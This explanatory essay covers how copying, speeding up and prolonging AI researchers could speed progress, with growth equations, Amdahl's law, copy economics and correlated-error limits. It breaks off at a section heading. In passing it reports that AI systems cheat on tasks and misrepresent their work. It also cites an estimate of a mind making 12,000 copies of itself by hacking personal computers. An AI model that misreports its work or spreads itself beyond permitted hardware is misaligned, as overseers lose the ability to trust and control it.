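# Cognitive enhancement without greater intelligence: how copying, unaging minds and mass-produced researchers could accelerate progress

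## Smarter minds, and more, faster or longer-lasting ones

Cognitive enhancement usually means making a mind better at reasoning. A society can also get more thinking done at the same level of ability if it has more minds, runs them faster, or keeps them at work longer. All three are slow or impossible to arrange with humans, who take decades to raise and train, think at roughly the speed their neurons allow, and age and retire. A trained AI system is software, so its owner can copy it, move it to faster hardware, and keep it for as long as the file survives. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree widely about how much these advantages alone would speed up research and economic growth.

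The best-known argument about machine intelligence concerns quality. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one cleverer still, and repeating this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separated this from the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had argued for in 1985. Suppose human-level machines design computer chips and need two years of their own working time to double the chips' speed. Once they run on the new chips, they can do the same work in one calendar year, then in six months, then in three. The intervals add up to four years at most, and the machines become faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so either explosion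 could happen without the other. He also noted that Solomonoff had considered a "population explosion" of artificial researchers. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, added that steps that do not speed up, such as physically building the computers, limit how short the intervals can become.

### Quality, speed and collective superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these possibilities their usual names in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing thinking system across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much more intelligent, able to do intellectual work that people in practice cannot.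 Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, compare these to a baker's options of baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a simulated brain running ten thousand times faster than a biological one, which would read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This is about right for a thesis that needs no laboratory, since four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of uninterrupted thought. Much smaller differences in speed also matter. Sotala pointed out that a mind 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month of thinking every year.

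One fast mind should manage whatever an equivalent group of normal-speed minds can, and it would finish some tasks sooner. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only somewhat sooner than one. *Superintelligence 5* explains that a group has to split the task into parts and spend effort on communication, and that it cannot finish any single part faster than one member can. The obvious exception is that groups often contain people who know different things and approach problems differently, but it suggests that one fast mind could try the different approaches in turn.

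Lifespan deserves its own heading in Bostrom's scheme, which has none for it, although he lists durability among the advantages of digital hardware. If a society trains a thousand researchers a year and each works for thirty-five years, it has thirty-five thousand researchers at work. Doubling the length of a career doubles that number without training more people, and the added years all belong to experienced researchers. *Superintelligence 5* invites readers to imagine a world in which people could live arbitrarily long by replacing worn parts, or could be copied cheaply with their skills intact. The second idea is close to the Duplicator, a later thought experiment about a machine that copies people.

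That leaves four ways to increase the thinking available to a society: better minds, more minds, faster minds and longer-lasting minds. From here on, the question is what changes when the number, speed and lifespan of minds vary but the quality of each mind stays fixed.

### Why fixed quality is an idealization

No existing AI system matches a person across the board, so "a copy of a good researcher" has no exact counterpart yet. Copying a current system multiplies the work it can do well, but every copy has the same gaps. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level overall. Their abilities are uneven within AI research too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best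 systems complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, and in some situations predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. Yet AI systems also cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve. Tests of research engineering also leave out much of the job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they omit managing ambiguous goals and the often long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm helped.

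Quality and quantity are also hard to separate inside a single machine. Sotala suggested that extra parallel hardware might act like a larger working memory, so that one mind could follow more trains of thought and weigh more considerations before deciding. That seems closer to having a better mind than to having more minds. Over a longer period, each form of superintelligence could also help create the others. Bostrom distinguished the tasks a form can do directly from its "indirect reach", which includes what it could do after building the other forms, and he thought all three had the same indirect reach. A large enough group of ordinary minds, for example, might invent a better mind. Chan and colleagues accordingly expect automation to produce a research workforce that is "larger, smarter, and faster".

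So the fixed-quality case is useful for studying the separate limits on the number, speed and lifespan of minds, but it shouldn't be read as a forecast. An estimate that also includes rising quality cannot show which of those limits matters.

### Weights, instances, training and running

Copying a present-day AI model is an ordinary computer operation. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, a program shows the model data or sets it problems, and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. This can take three months or more for the largest models, according to Chan and colleagues. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to produce an answer or carry out a task. Running does not normally change the weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) classes them as parameters that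 training alters and that usually stay fixed after deployment.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and working memory. Many instances can run from the same weights at once, one debugging a program while another reads papers. The instructions and documents an instance receives are not stored in the weights, so by default whatever it learns while working is lost when it stops, and the next instance starts from the same trained state. This is easy to change, because software can also save and copy the working memory. Genewein and colleagues count it among the advantages of digital minds that an operator can start, halt and resume instances as needed, each with its accumulated experience intact, and can move them to new machines when the old ones wear out.

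The computing power used to train a model determines how good it is, while the computing power used to run it, called inference compute, determines how many instances can work at once and how fast. For a model of a given quality, the size of an artificial workforce depends mainly on inference compute.

### How research effort becomes progress

Extra researchers anywhere can benefit people everywhere because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Charles Jones (2019) explains this in *Paul Romer*, his review of the economist's Nobel-winning work. Most goods are rival, so while one person is using a computer or an hour of a surgeon's time, nobody else can use it. One of Romer's favourite examples of a nonrival idea was oral rehydration therapy, a cheap mixture of minerals, salts, sugar and water that saves children from dying of diarrhoea. Once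 someone had worked out the right proportions, the recipe could save any number of children. Similarly, the invention of the spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive, whereas an extra computer does so for only one. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per person.

In Romer's terms, AI models depend on both nonrival and rival goods. The weights are nonrival, like a recipe, because any number of machines can use them at once. The chips that run each instance are rival goods, and someone has to pay for them.

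Growth economists summarize the link between research and progress in one equation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it for AI research as

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

and the same form serves for technology in general. The symbols are:

- A, the level of technology, and dA/dt, the speed at which that level rises.
- R, research effort, or how much research is going on.
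- λ (lambda), a number above 0 and no greater than 1, which captures duplication of effort. At λ = 1, twice the research gives twice the pace. Below 1 it gives less, because people working at the same time partly find the same things.
- β (beta), a number above 0, which captures ideas getting harder to find. The higher it is, the more each advance adds to the cost of the next proportional gain.
- δ (delta), a constant that converts research effort into units of progress.

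Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ R^λ A^(−β), which is easier to interpret. Jones uses this version with λ set to 1, and in his older papers he writes φ for 1 − β.

If technology is improving by 2% a year and λ is 0.5, a lasting hundredfold jump in research effort overnight would raise growth to 20% a year, because 100 to the power 0.5 is 10. (Chan and colleagues note that the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.) *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, which would make the same jump multiply growth by about 32 instead of 10.

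After the jump, R is constant but A keeps rising, and growth slows because A^β is in the denominator of the growth rate. With β = 1, growth falls to 10% after five years, by which time technology has doubled. After forty-five years growth is back at 2%, and technology is at ten times its starting level. With β = 2, growth returns to 2% in half the time, when technology has only about tripled. The temporary burst still leaves technology at a higher level than it would otherwise have reached. In the β = 1 case, keeping research effort at its original level for the same forty-five years would not quite have doubled technology.

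A single increase in the number of researchers, however large, therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. For technology to keep growing at a constant rate, research effort has to grow at β/λ times that rate. This is hard to sustain with human researchers because, as Jones observes, their number can grow only as fast as the population in the long run. The number of copies of a trained model depends instead on the supply of chips and how efficiently the software uses them, both of which can grow much faster than the population.

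The equation combines all research effort into a single number, R, so it treats more researchers and faster researchers alike. But λ describes how researchers get in each other's way when they work at the same time, and a researcher who thinks faster does not duplicate her own work. If every researcher, and everything she had to wait for, ran ten times faster, the same discoveries would arrive in a tenth of the time. Ten times as many researchers would speed up progress only about 3.2-fold, at λ = 0.5. Tadepalli objects to the single number for a different reason, which is that it implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That objection is weaker when the extra researchers are copies of the same mind, though even then R cannot show whether a problem is too hard for all of them.

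### Amdahl's law

The clause "and everything she had to wait for" is doing a lot of work. In practice some steps do not speed up, and the standard way to reckon with them comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl considered a program of which only a fraction f could run on many processors at once. If the whole job used to take one hour, the remaining part still takes 1 − f hours, and n processors cut the rest to f/n. So

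speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 90% of an hour-long job can be sped up, f is 0.9. No number of processors can shorten the other six minutes, so the job can never run more than ten times faster.

| Share of the job that speeds up | That part goes 10× faster | 100× faster | 1,000× faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 91× | 100× |

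Most of the benefit comes from the first processors added. With f at 90%, going from ten processors to a hundred nearly doubles the overall speedup, but going from a hundred to a thousand adds less than a tenth. The formula also works if n is how many times faster a mind thinks and 1 − f is the share of time spent waiting for an experiment. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents, where the step that extra agents cannot shorten is human judgment about the unfamiliar parts of a task. Jones (2026) makes the corresponding point about whole economies in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calling such steps "weak links". People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute.

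In a well-known reply, the computer scientist John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on a bigger job rather than run the same one faster, and that it is usually the parallel part of the job that grows. A laboratory with a thousand AI researchers might still wait a month for each experiment, but it could prepare and analyse far more experiments in that month. How much this helps depends on whether researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

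Amdahl's ceiling also holds only if no amount of the sped-up work can make up for a shortage of the rest. Tadepalli's model relaxes this condition. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and computing power is unlimited. If the tasks cannot substitute for one another, human researchers concentrate on the remaining 10%, and total research effort rises tenfold, as in Amdahl's formula. With the modest substitution that Tadepalli assumes, research effort can rise at most about 370-fold, which would speed up progress about 19-fold if λ is 0.5.

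## Copying a trained mind, and what a copy costs

Duplication means making a working copy of a trained mind, with its skills and if wanted its memories, without training it again. It could multiply the number of researchers a hundredfold as fast as someone can find computers for the copies to run on. (Duplication of effort, the λ in the growth equation, is a separate matter.)

Cloning a person copies their DNA but not what they have learned, so the clone starts life as a baby and somebody has to raise and teach it. Sotala put the usual wait before productive work at nine months of pregnancy plus two to three decades, and the cost of raising an American child to eighteen at between $216,000 and $252,000. A trained AI model is a file, so it can be copied like an ordinary program. But an extra copy of a capable AI system can take on a job itself, while an extra copy of a spreadsheet does nothing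 until a person uses it. The AI system is also far more expensive to run, because a large model occupies several of the most expensive chips on the market, while a spreadsheet uses a small fraction of one laptop's capacity. Making the copy costs next to nothing, so almost the whole cost of an extra AI worker is the cost of running it.

### From uploads to the Duplicator

The economist Robin Hanson discussed copying minds in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), before there were any AI systems worth copying. He supposed that engineers would learn to imitate the brain before they learned to build intelligence from scratch. They would take a brain apart, record the state of each small unit and its connections, and run a model of the whole on a computer. They would not need to know how the brain thinks, just as a programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding it. The resulting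 "upload" would have the original person's skills and memories, and anyone with the file could copy it.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is a book-length forecast of a world in which employers train an emulated worker, or "em", once and then copy it a million times. In its scenario, nobody knows how to make ems much cleverer, because brains remain poorly understood and only a limited set of tweaks helps. The book is therefore an unusually pure study of what copying can do while ability stays fixed, although it is fixed at a high level, since competition leaves copies about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medalists and heads of state.

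The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky simplified the point in *The Duplicator* (2021) by leaving out the computers. He borrowed a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one Calvin into two identical Calvins. In his version, each copy starts from the person's present state of mind or an earlier one, so he could make a replica of himself as of January 1, 2015. The number of copies is unlimited, but each costs a noticeable amount to make.

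Karnofsky uses the machine mainly to argue for explosive economic growth, but it is also a good way to think about scarce talent. Some people have a combination of skill, experience and contacts that makes them very hard to replace. They have far more demands on their time than they can meet, and many other people work around their schedules. One of his examples is the biologist Jennifer Doudna, who shared a 2020 Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR. Some copies of her could follow up the ideas she has no time for, others could go into physics, chemistry and computer science, and all of them could collaborate.

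How much this would add depends on what made the original scarce. Doudna's judgment and knowledge of biology would copy immediately. A copy who went into physics would start as a very able student and need years to learn the subject, but the machine could then make as many copies of that physicist as anyone wanted. It would not copy her laboratory, equipment or junior colleagues. Karnofsky also counts reputation and relationships among the things that make people scarce, and these are harder to copy than skill. A thousand copies of a president could meet a thousand voters, as he suggests, but only one of them could hold the office.

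### What a copy can include

Copying a mind also copies its current condition, so the timing matters. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, pointed out that people's output varies greatly with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and stops while they sleep. The operator of an emulated worker could save its state regularly and choose the snapshot from its best moment. The operator would then start a fresh copy from that snapshot for each short task and delete it when the task was done. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson expects a saving of a factor of two or three from similar short-lived copies, which he calls "spurs", but notes that they give up the chance to learn from their work.

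Language models do not get tired, so they have less to gain from a rested state. But their work often gets worse as their working memory fills with old material, and restarting from a clean saved state helps.

A snapshot may be more useful for research if it includes preparation. Shulman suggested taking a new one after the worker has learned what a job requires, then using copies to do the parts of the job. Suppose an AI instance needs an hour to read the code and records of an experiment before it can run any of fifty separate analyses, each of which takes ten minutes. Fifty instances that each start from scratch use about fifty-eight instance-hours, mostly to read the same material. If one instance does the reading and the operator then copies it fifty times, the total is a little over nine. Both methods take seventy minutes from start to finish, so copying saves computing power but not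 time.

Sotala considered copying only part of a mind. If a skill forms a self-contained module, one mind can master it and pass it to all the others. Engineers already do something like this with adapters, small files of weight changes that improve a model at a particular kind of work. An operator could also copy a whole team. Hanson proposed this in 1994 under the name "team families", and in *The Age of Em* it is the usual practice. The members of a copied team already know how to work together, unlike the strangers who fill a fast-growing human organization.

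Copying also makes trial and error easier. Shulman imagined giving different kinds of education to thousands or millions of copies of one worker, testing them, and using the best as the template for the next generation. Karnofsky's companion essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, describes a milder version in which someone makes hundreds of copies to try different ways of learning a skill and keeps the most successful. After a few rounds, the minds are better than the original, so this is no longer a case of copying minds of fixed quality.

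Most of these schemes involve ending a great many copies, and a human-like copy might object. Shulman argued that competition would favour groups he called superorganisms, made up of related emulations that would accept deletion for the sake of the group. These groups could use their computers more productively and so outbid everyone else for hardware. Hanson thought many uploads would come to see the end of a short-lived copy as something like forgetting what happened at a party. Whether or not Hanson is right about uploads, companies that run AI models already start and stop instances routinely.

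### How copies pool what they learn

Two copies begin to differ as soon as they start different jobs. To share what they have learned, people have to talk, write or demonstrate, and Geoffrey Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls teaching of this kind "a slow and painful process". Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has explained in many talks and interviews how digital copies can avoid it. The clearest version is in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, and it goes roughly as follows:

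1. An engineer puts identical copies of a model on different machines and gives each copy different data.
2. Each copy works out how it would change its own weights to take in the data it saw.
3. The machines exchange these proposals and average them, weight by weight.
4. Every copy makes the average change, which leaves them all identical again and ready for more data.

Suppose four copies compute changes of +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 to the same weight. All four then add the average, 0.1. Each copy now reflects a little of the other three's data without having processed it. Developers already ordinarily train large models this way, which is how the models get through so much material. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton estimates that a large language model has about a trillion connections, 1% as many as a human brain, but thousands of times more experience than a person.

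Copies with a trillion weights exchange something like a trillion bits in each round. Hinton estimates in the notes titled *Geoffrey Hinton* that a sentence carries a few hundred bits at most. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in 2025, he concluded that digital systems are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information. This overstates their advantage in sharing useful knowledge, since most of those trillion bits make tiny adjustments. A short sentence such as "the samples were contaminated" can overturn a year's work, because the listener already knows what it implies. The advantage is probably largest for knowledge that is hard to put into words, like how to recognize a face.

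Averaging also works only if each weight plays the same role in every copy. People cannot average their brains because no two brains have matching neurons. Averaging two separately trained models usually fails too, because each has arranged what it learned in its own way. ArtDog Istanbul's *We Do Need to Talk!* gives another of Hinton's conditions, that the computers must operate in exactly the same way. When the networks differ, engineers can instead use distillation, training one network to imitate another's outputs. *Modern GLOM* (2026), a paper on neural networks that represent wholes and their parts, notes that sharing weights conveys far more information than distillation does.

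This has two limits for a workforce. First, averaging a thousand proposals gives one well-informed step, which is worth less than a thousand successive steps. Second, the averaging happens during training, so a million instances of a finished model can work all day without learning from one another, unless the company turns their work into training data and updates their shared weights. In the meantime, they can exchange notes as people do. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI systems can also store and replay each other's experience in full, though a record of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to decide, perhaps because it may leave out the reasons for them.

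Genewein and colleagues list this kind of sharing among six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. The last column below relates these advantages to the quality, number, speed and lifespan of minds.

| Digital advantage | What it allows | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books in seconds | Speed |
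| Internal processing speed | Thinking faster on quicker or more parallel hardware | Speed |
| Working memory and memorization | Holding much more in mind, and memorizing large parts of the internet | Quality |
| Substrate independence | Moving to another computer, possibly while running | Lifespan |
| Lossless replication | Copying and backing up both the program and its memories | Number and lifespan |
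| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Replaying others' experience, or averaging weight changes | Quality, and the value of numbers |

They also mention disadvantages of digital systems: these have to convert signals whenever they deal with the physical world, and analog computing could in principle use less energy.

### Why pay falls to the cost of the hardware

Cheap copying would drastically lower pay. Hanson's example from 1994 is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, who would start without the original's job, spouse or possessions. If the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, the original might well agree. If lawyers' wages were high, the copy could even borrow the money for her own computer and repay it. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, and each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wages.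 The copying stops when wages reach the lowest level that any one such lawyer will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, but many of the previous ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those working are copies of the same woman.

In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said the resulting wage is the sum of three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware costs $20,000 a year, and the trainer spends $5 million and wants to recover it within a year from 10,000 copies. Training then adds only $500 to each wage, so a copy earns $20,500 plus the extra, no matter what lawyers used to earn. That extra stays small if there are plenty of rivals. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that once there are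 ems of 1,000 different people and 1,000 useful tweaks to choose from, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and its utilities.

Much of the argument also applies to AI models, although the companies that own them set prices instead of the models negotiating wages. If several companies sell equally good models, they can undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running an instance. A company with no close rival can keep its price well above that. Hanson and Shulman both foresaw this for uploads, where a family of copies could hold out for higher pay by agreeing to limit its numbers. Prices should therefore fall closest to cost for older abilities, which many companies can supply. Genewein and colleagues predict that the work today's models can do will become a commodity with interchangeable suppliers.

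A copy's pay and hardware costs can also meet at a higher level than Hanson's word "subsistence" suggests. As long as a copy earns more than its computer costs to rent, people will want more computers, and Shulman noted that they would bid up the rent until it equalled the falling wage. If chip factories cannot expand quickly, much of the benefit of copying goes to whoever owns the chips.

People in the same jobs are likely to fare badly eventually. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models machines that at first do only the jobs they are best at, which makes the remaining human work more valuable and raises wages. Later they take over most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Total wealth still rises in his model, so people who own shares or land could end up richer even if their wages were low.

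Cheap copies would change which research projects are worth attempting. A laboratory that pays a scarce scientist $200,000 a year has to save her for its most promising questions. If a copy of equal ability costs $5,000 a year to run, the laboratory can assign one to a project that has only a small chance of producing anything valuable.

### How many instances a training run could become

Early guesses about the number of copies were based on little evidence. In 2012, Sotala calculated that a mind spreading by hacking personal computers might make 12,000 copies of itself, assuming computers a hundred times more powerful than those of the time. For language models, the computers used for training are a better starting point, because they can also run the model.

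Let N be the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To process one token, the computer performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 2N operations. During training it also has to work backwards through the network to find out how to change each weight, which takes about another 4N. So training takes about 6ND operations in all, while producing a token afterwards takes about 2N. The computing power for one training run could therefore produce

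6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

A bigger model takes more computing power to run, but it also takes proportionally more to train on the same data, so the ratio between the two does not depend on the model's size.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. The computing power for such a run could instead generate 45 trillion tokens. An instance that produces ten tokens a second, or seven to eight words, would produce about 315 million in a year of continuous running, so 45 trillion tokens come to some 143,000 instance-years. If the training took three months, the same chips could run about 570,000 instances at once as soon as it finished. The instances wouldn't need sleep or weekends, so each could work more than four times as many hours a year as a full-time employee.

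Running 570,000 instances is not equivalent to having 570,000 researchers. Ten tokens a second is much faster than most people talk, but a model may spend thousands of tokens on false starts that an experienced person would skip. The figure of 45 trillion tokens is also too high, because chips process many tokens at once during training, whereas an instance has to finish one token before it can start the next. Chips that produce text are therefore often idle while data arrives from memory.

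Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for success, can push the estimate up or down. The attempts take a lot of computing power, so a company that trains this way needs more chips than 6ND implies and can run more instances on them afterwards. But this training also teaches models to reason at length before they answer, so each task takes more tokens.

### Memory and electricity

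The calculation also leaves out memory, which often runs out long before computing power does. Sharing one set of weights saves a lot of memory. *Modern GLOM* notes that separate copies of its networks quickly fill a chip's memory, while a single copy can process many queries as one batch. But instances generally cannot share their working memory, which grows with every token they read or write.

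The larger of Meta's original Llama 3 models, whose design is public, shows how much this matters. It has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes, and its working memory takes about a third of a megabyte per token. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory. If computing speed were the only limit, the server could run about 5,700 instances at ten tokens a second each. But the weights leave only 500 gigabytes for working memory. An instance with 100,000 tokens in working memory, about the length of a novel, needs 33 gigabytes, so only fifteen fit. With 1,000 tokens each, about 1,500 fit.

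Researchers need long memories to keep track of papers, code, earlier results and what has already failed. Newer designs store working memory several times more compactly, and operators can move it to cheaper storage while an instance waits for an experiment. Snapshots also save space, because fifty copies that have all read the same documents need only one stored version of that part of their memory.

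The same server draws about ten kilowatts at full load. That is nearly 700 watts for each of the fifteen instances with long memories, or about 7 watts for each of the 1,500 with short ones. A human brain uses about 20 watts. Leaving aside the power for cooling, a one-gigawatt data centre could run 100,000 such servers, enough for between 1.5 million and 150 million instances of this fairly small and dated model. Any estimate of the number of "digital workers" therefore depends heavily on how much memory each one needs.

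Hinton regards the high energy use as one drawback of copying. Exact copies need digital hardware that behaves identically everywhere, which requires precise manufacturing and a lot of power. Analog hardware could use much less power by exploiting the quirks of each device, but then the knowledge would be useless on any other device and would be lost when the original failed.

### Falling prices and larger fleets

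When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it charged $10 per million tokens of output. At that price, running an instance that produces ten tokens a second costs about $3,150 a year, plus the cost of input. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of achieving a fixed score on standard tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that it has fallen thirteenfold a year. If the lower estimate has held since GPT-5's release, running a model of the same ability for a year now costs a few hundred dollars. The newest models cost more, and input can cost more than output when an agent keeps rereading long documents.

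Prices fall partly because of competition, which can reduce profit margins only so far. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the underlying cost of the same AI work also falls at least fourfold a year, because hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year and better algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of about three. At a fourfold annual drop, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

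Genewein and colleagues get a much larger figure by including spending on hardware, which has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the three trends gives about tenfold annual growth in effective compute, meaning physical computing power times the efficiency of the software. At that rate, each instance that can run today would become ten billion after a decade, more than the number of people alive. This is not a plausible forecast, because ten years of 2.5-fold growth would multiply spending by about 9,500, turning $100 billion a year into $950 trillion, several times what the world now produces. Genewein and colleagues allow for such doubts. With a constant budget, their fourfold annual fall in cost would still pay for about a million times as many instances after ten years, if the other two trends last that long.

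Companies may not use these gains to run more copies. More capable models may need much more computing power, and a company that could run either a million more copies of its present model or a thousand copies of a better one will often choose the better one. Some of the new chips will also go to training and experiments instead of running instances for customers. The million is an upper limit on what copying alone could contribute at today's model quality if those trends continue.

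The first jump in numbers could still be very sudden. Sotala discusses a possible "hardware overhang", in which the computers needed to run digital minds exist well before the software does. Copying a file onto chips already installed takes minutes or hours. Once those chips are full, further growth has to wait for more efficient software or for new chips and power supplies, which take years to plan and build. Karnofsky suggests that digital workers could speed this up by designing better chips and solar panels and by directing robots in mines and factories. They could take on design soonest because it already happens on computers, whereas the mines and factories would first need the robots.

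## When copies think alike

The thousandth copy of a researcher costs as much to run as the first, but it may add much less. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) argues that instances of a model would have much the same biases even if each were as clever as Einstein, and that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

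Einstein helped to found quantum theory but never accepted that chance plays a basic part in it. Niels Bohr did accept this, and spent years refining his view in response to Einstein's objections. A hundred Einsteins would presumably all have had the same reservation. But nobody can test this, and the remark assumes that all hundred would work on the same problem.

A critic challenged that assumption in a July 2025 discussion of the paper *rebooting the singularity* on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that running two AI systems is not like hiring two people, because each person brings different ideas and training while each AI is "an identical clone". One of the paper's two writers replied with a hypothetical example in which a leading AI laboratory can either copy Ava, a talented engineer, n times or hire n more engineers. Ava's copies would start out knowing only what she knows, but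 they could retrain and have new ideas, as engineers do all the time. They would also work on different tasks rather than all trying to improve the answer to one. Talented engineers are in limited supply, so the more the laboratory hired, the further the new engineers would fall below Ava's ability on average. The writer concluded that research effort would grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

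The critic accepted this for the first couple of copies but thought a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with Ava's blind spots built into everything it did. In terms of the growth equation, they disagreed about λ, the exponent for duplication of effort. It should be close to 1 while the Avas have separate things to do, and lower once they start having the same ideas.

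### A thousand opinions on one question

Suppose a laboratory asks n copies to estimate the same thing, such as how much an experiment will improve a model, and averages their answers. If their errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel out. If the copies tend to err in the same direction, the shared part of the error remains however many copies there are. Let σ² be the variance of one copy's error, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two copies, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is then

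σ² (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent opinions would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 copies and ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 99.9, so the copies are worth about ten independent opinions. A million copies would also be worth about ten, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Number of copies | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.4 |
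|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| Upper limit | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, took the formula from survey statistics, where it corrects for the tendency of people in one household to give similar answers. They estimated a ρ of between 0.41 and 0.61 for repeated attempts at maths problems by two of Meta's Llama 3 models, which makes 0.1 a generous figure. The attempts were correlated because some problems were hard every time and others easy. They also warn that the formula applies to averages and not to votes. As more copies vote, the result settles on the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, adding votes makes a wrong result more likely.

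None of this applies when the copies work on different tasks. If fifty copies each repair a different program, the laboratory gets fifty repaired programs, however alike the copies are. But the same subtle mistake may turn up in all fifty, and a copy that reviews the work may miss it too. And if the copies choose their own projects, they may all choose the same ones.

### Many tries at one problem

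Copies that think alike can also be useful on a single problem if one success is enough. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt the same problems up to 10,000 times, with some randomness in each attempt, and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one try each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one try. On competitive programming problems, a small Google model went from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000. Newer models do far better on the first try, but the way coverage grew is still informative. It often rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in tries.

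Growth is this slow because problems differ in difficulty. If each try has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At least one of 250 tries succeeds 92% of the time if p is 1%, but only 2.5% of the time if p is one in 10,000. The easier problems are soon solved, and most later tries go to problems that are nearly out of reach. Some may be completely out of reach: models from the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 tries. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) explains why extending such curves beyond the number of tries observed is risky. After 250 failures, a problem with a one-in-10,000 chance of being solved looks much the same as one with no chance.

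Someone or something also has to recognize the right answer. Software tests and proof checkers do this automatically, so for code and formal proofs, more coverage means more solved problems. For maths word problems without such a checker, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and a separate model trained to score answers. When a Llama 3 model went from 100 to 10,000 tries, its coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick found a similar gap when a smaller Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. At least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%. *ScaleDiag* (2026) reports the same pattern in locating the right spot on a computer screen. Making eight tries instead of one raised coverage by 5 to 11 percentage points, but picking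 the most central of the eight answers changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points.

A thousand copies of a mathematician who writes computer-checkable proofs could therefore be far more useful on a single problem than a thousand copies of a historian.

### Whether copies have the same ideas

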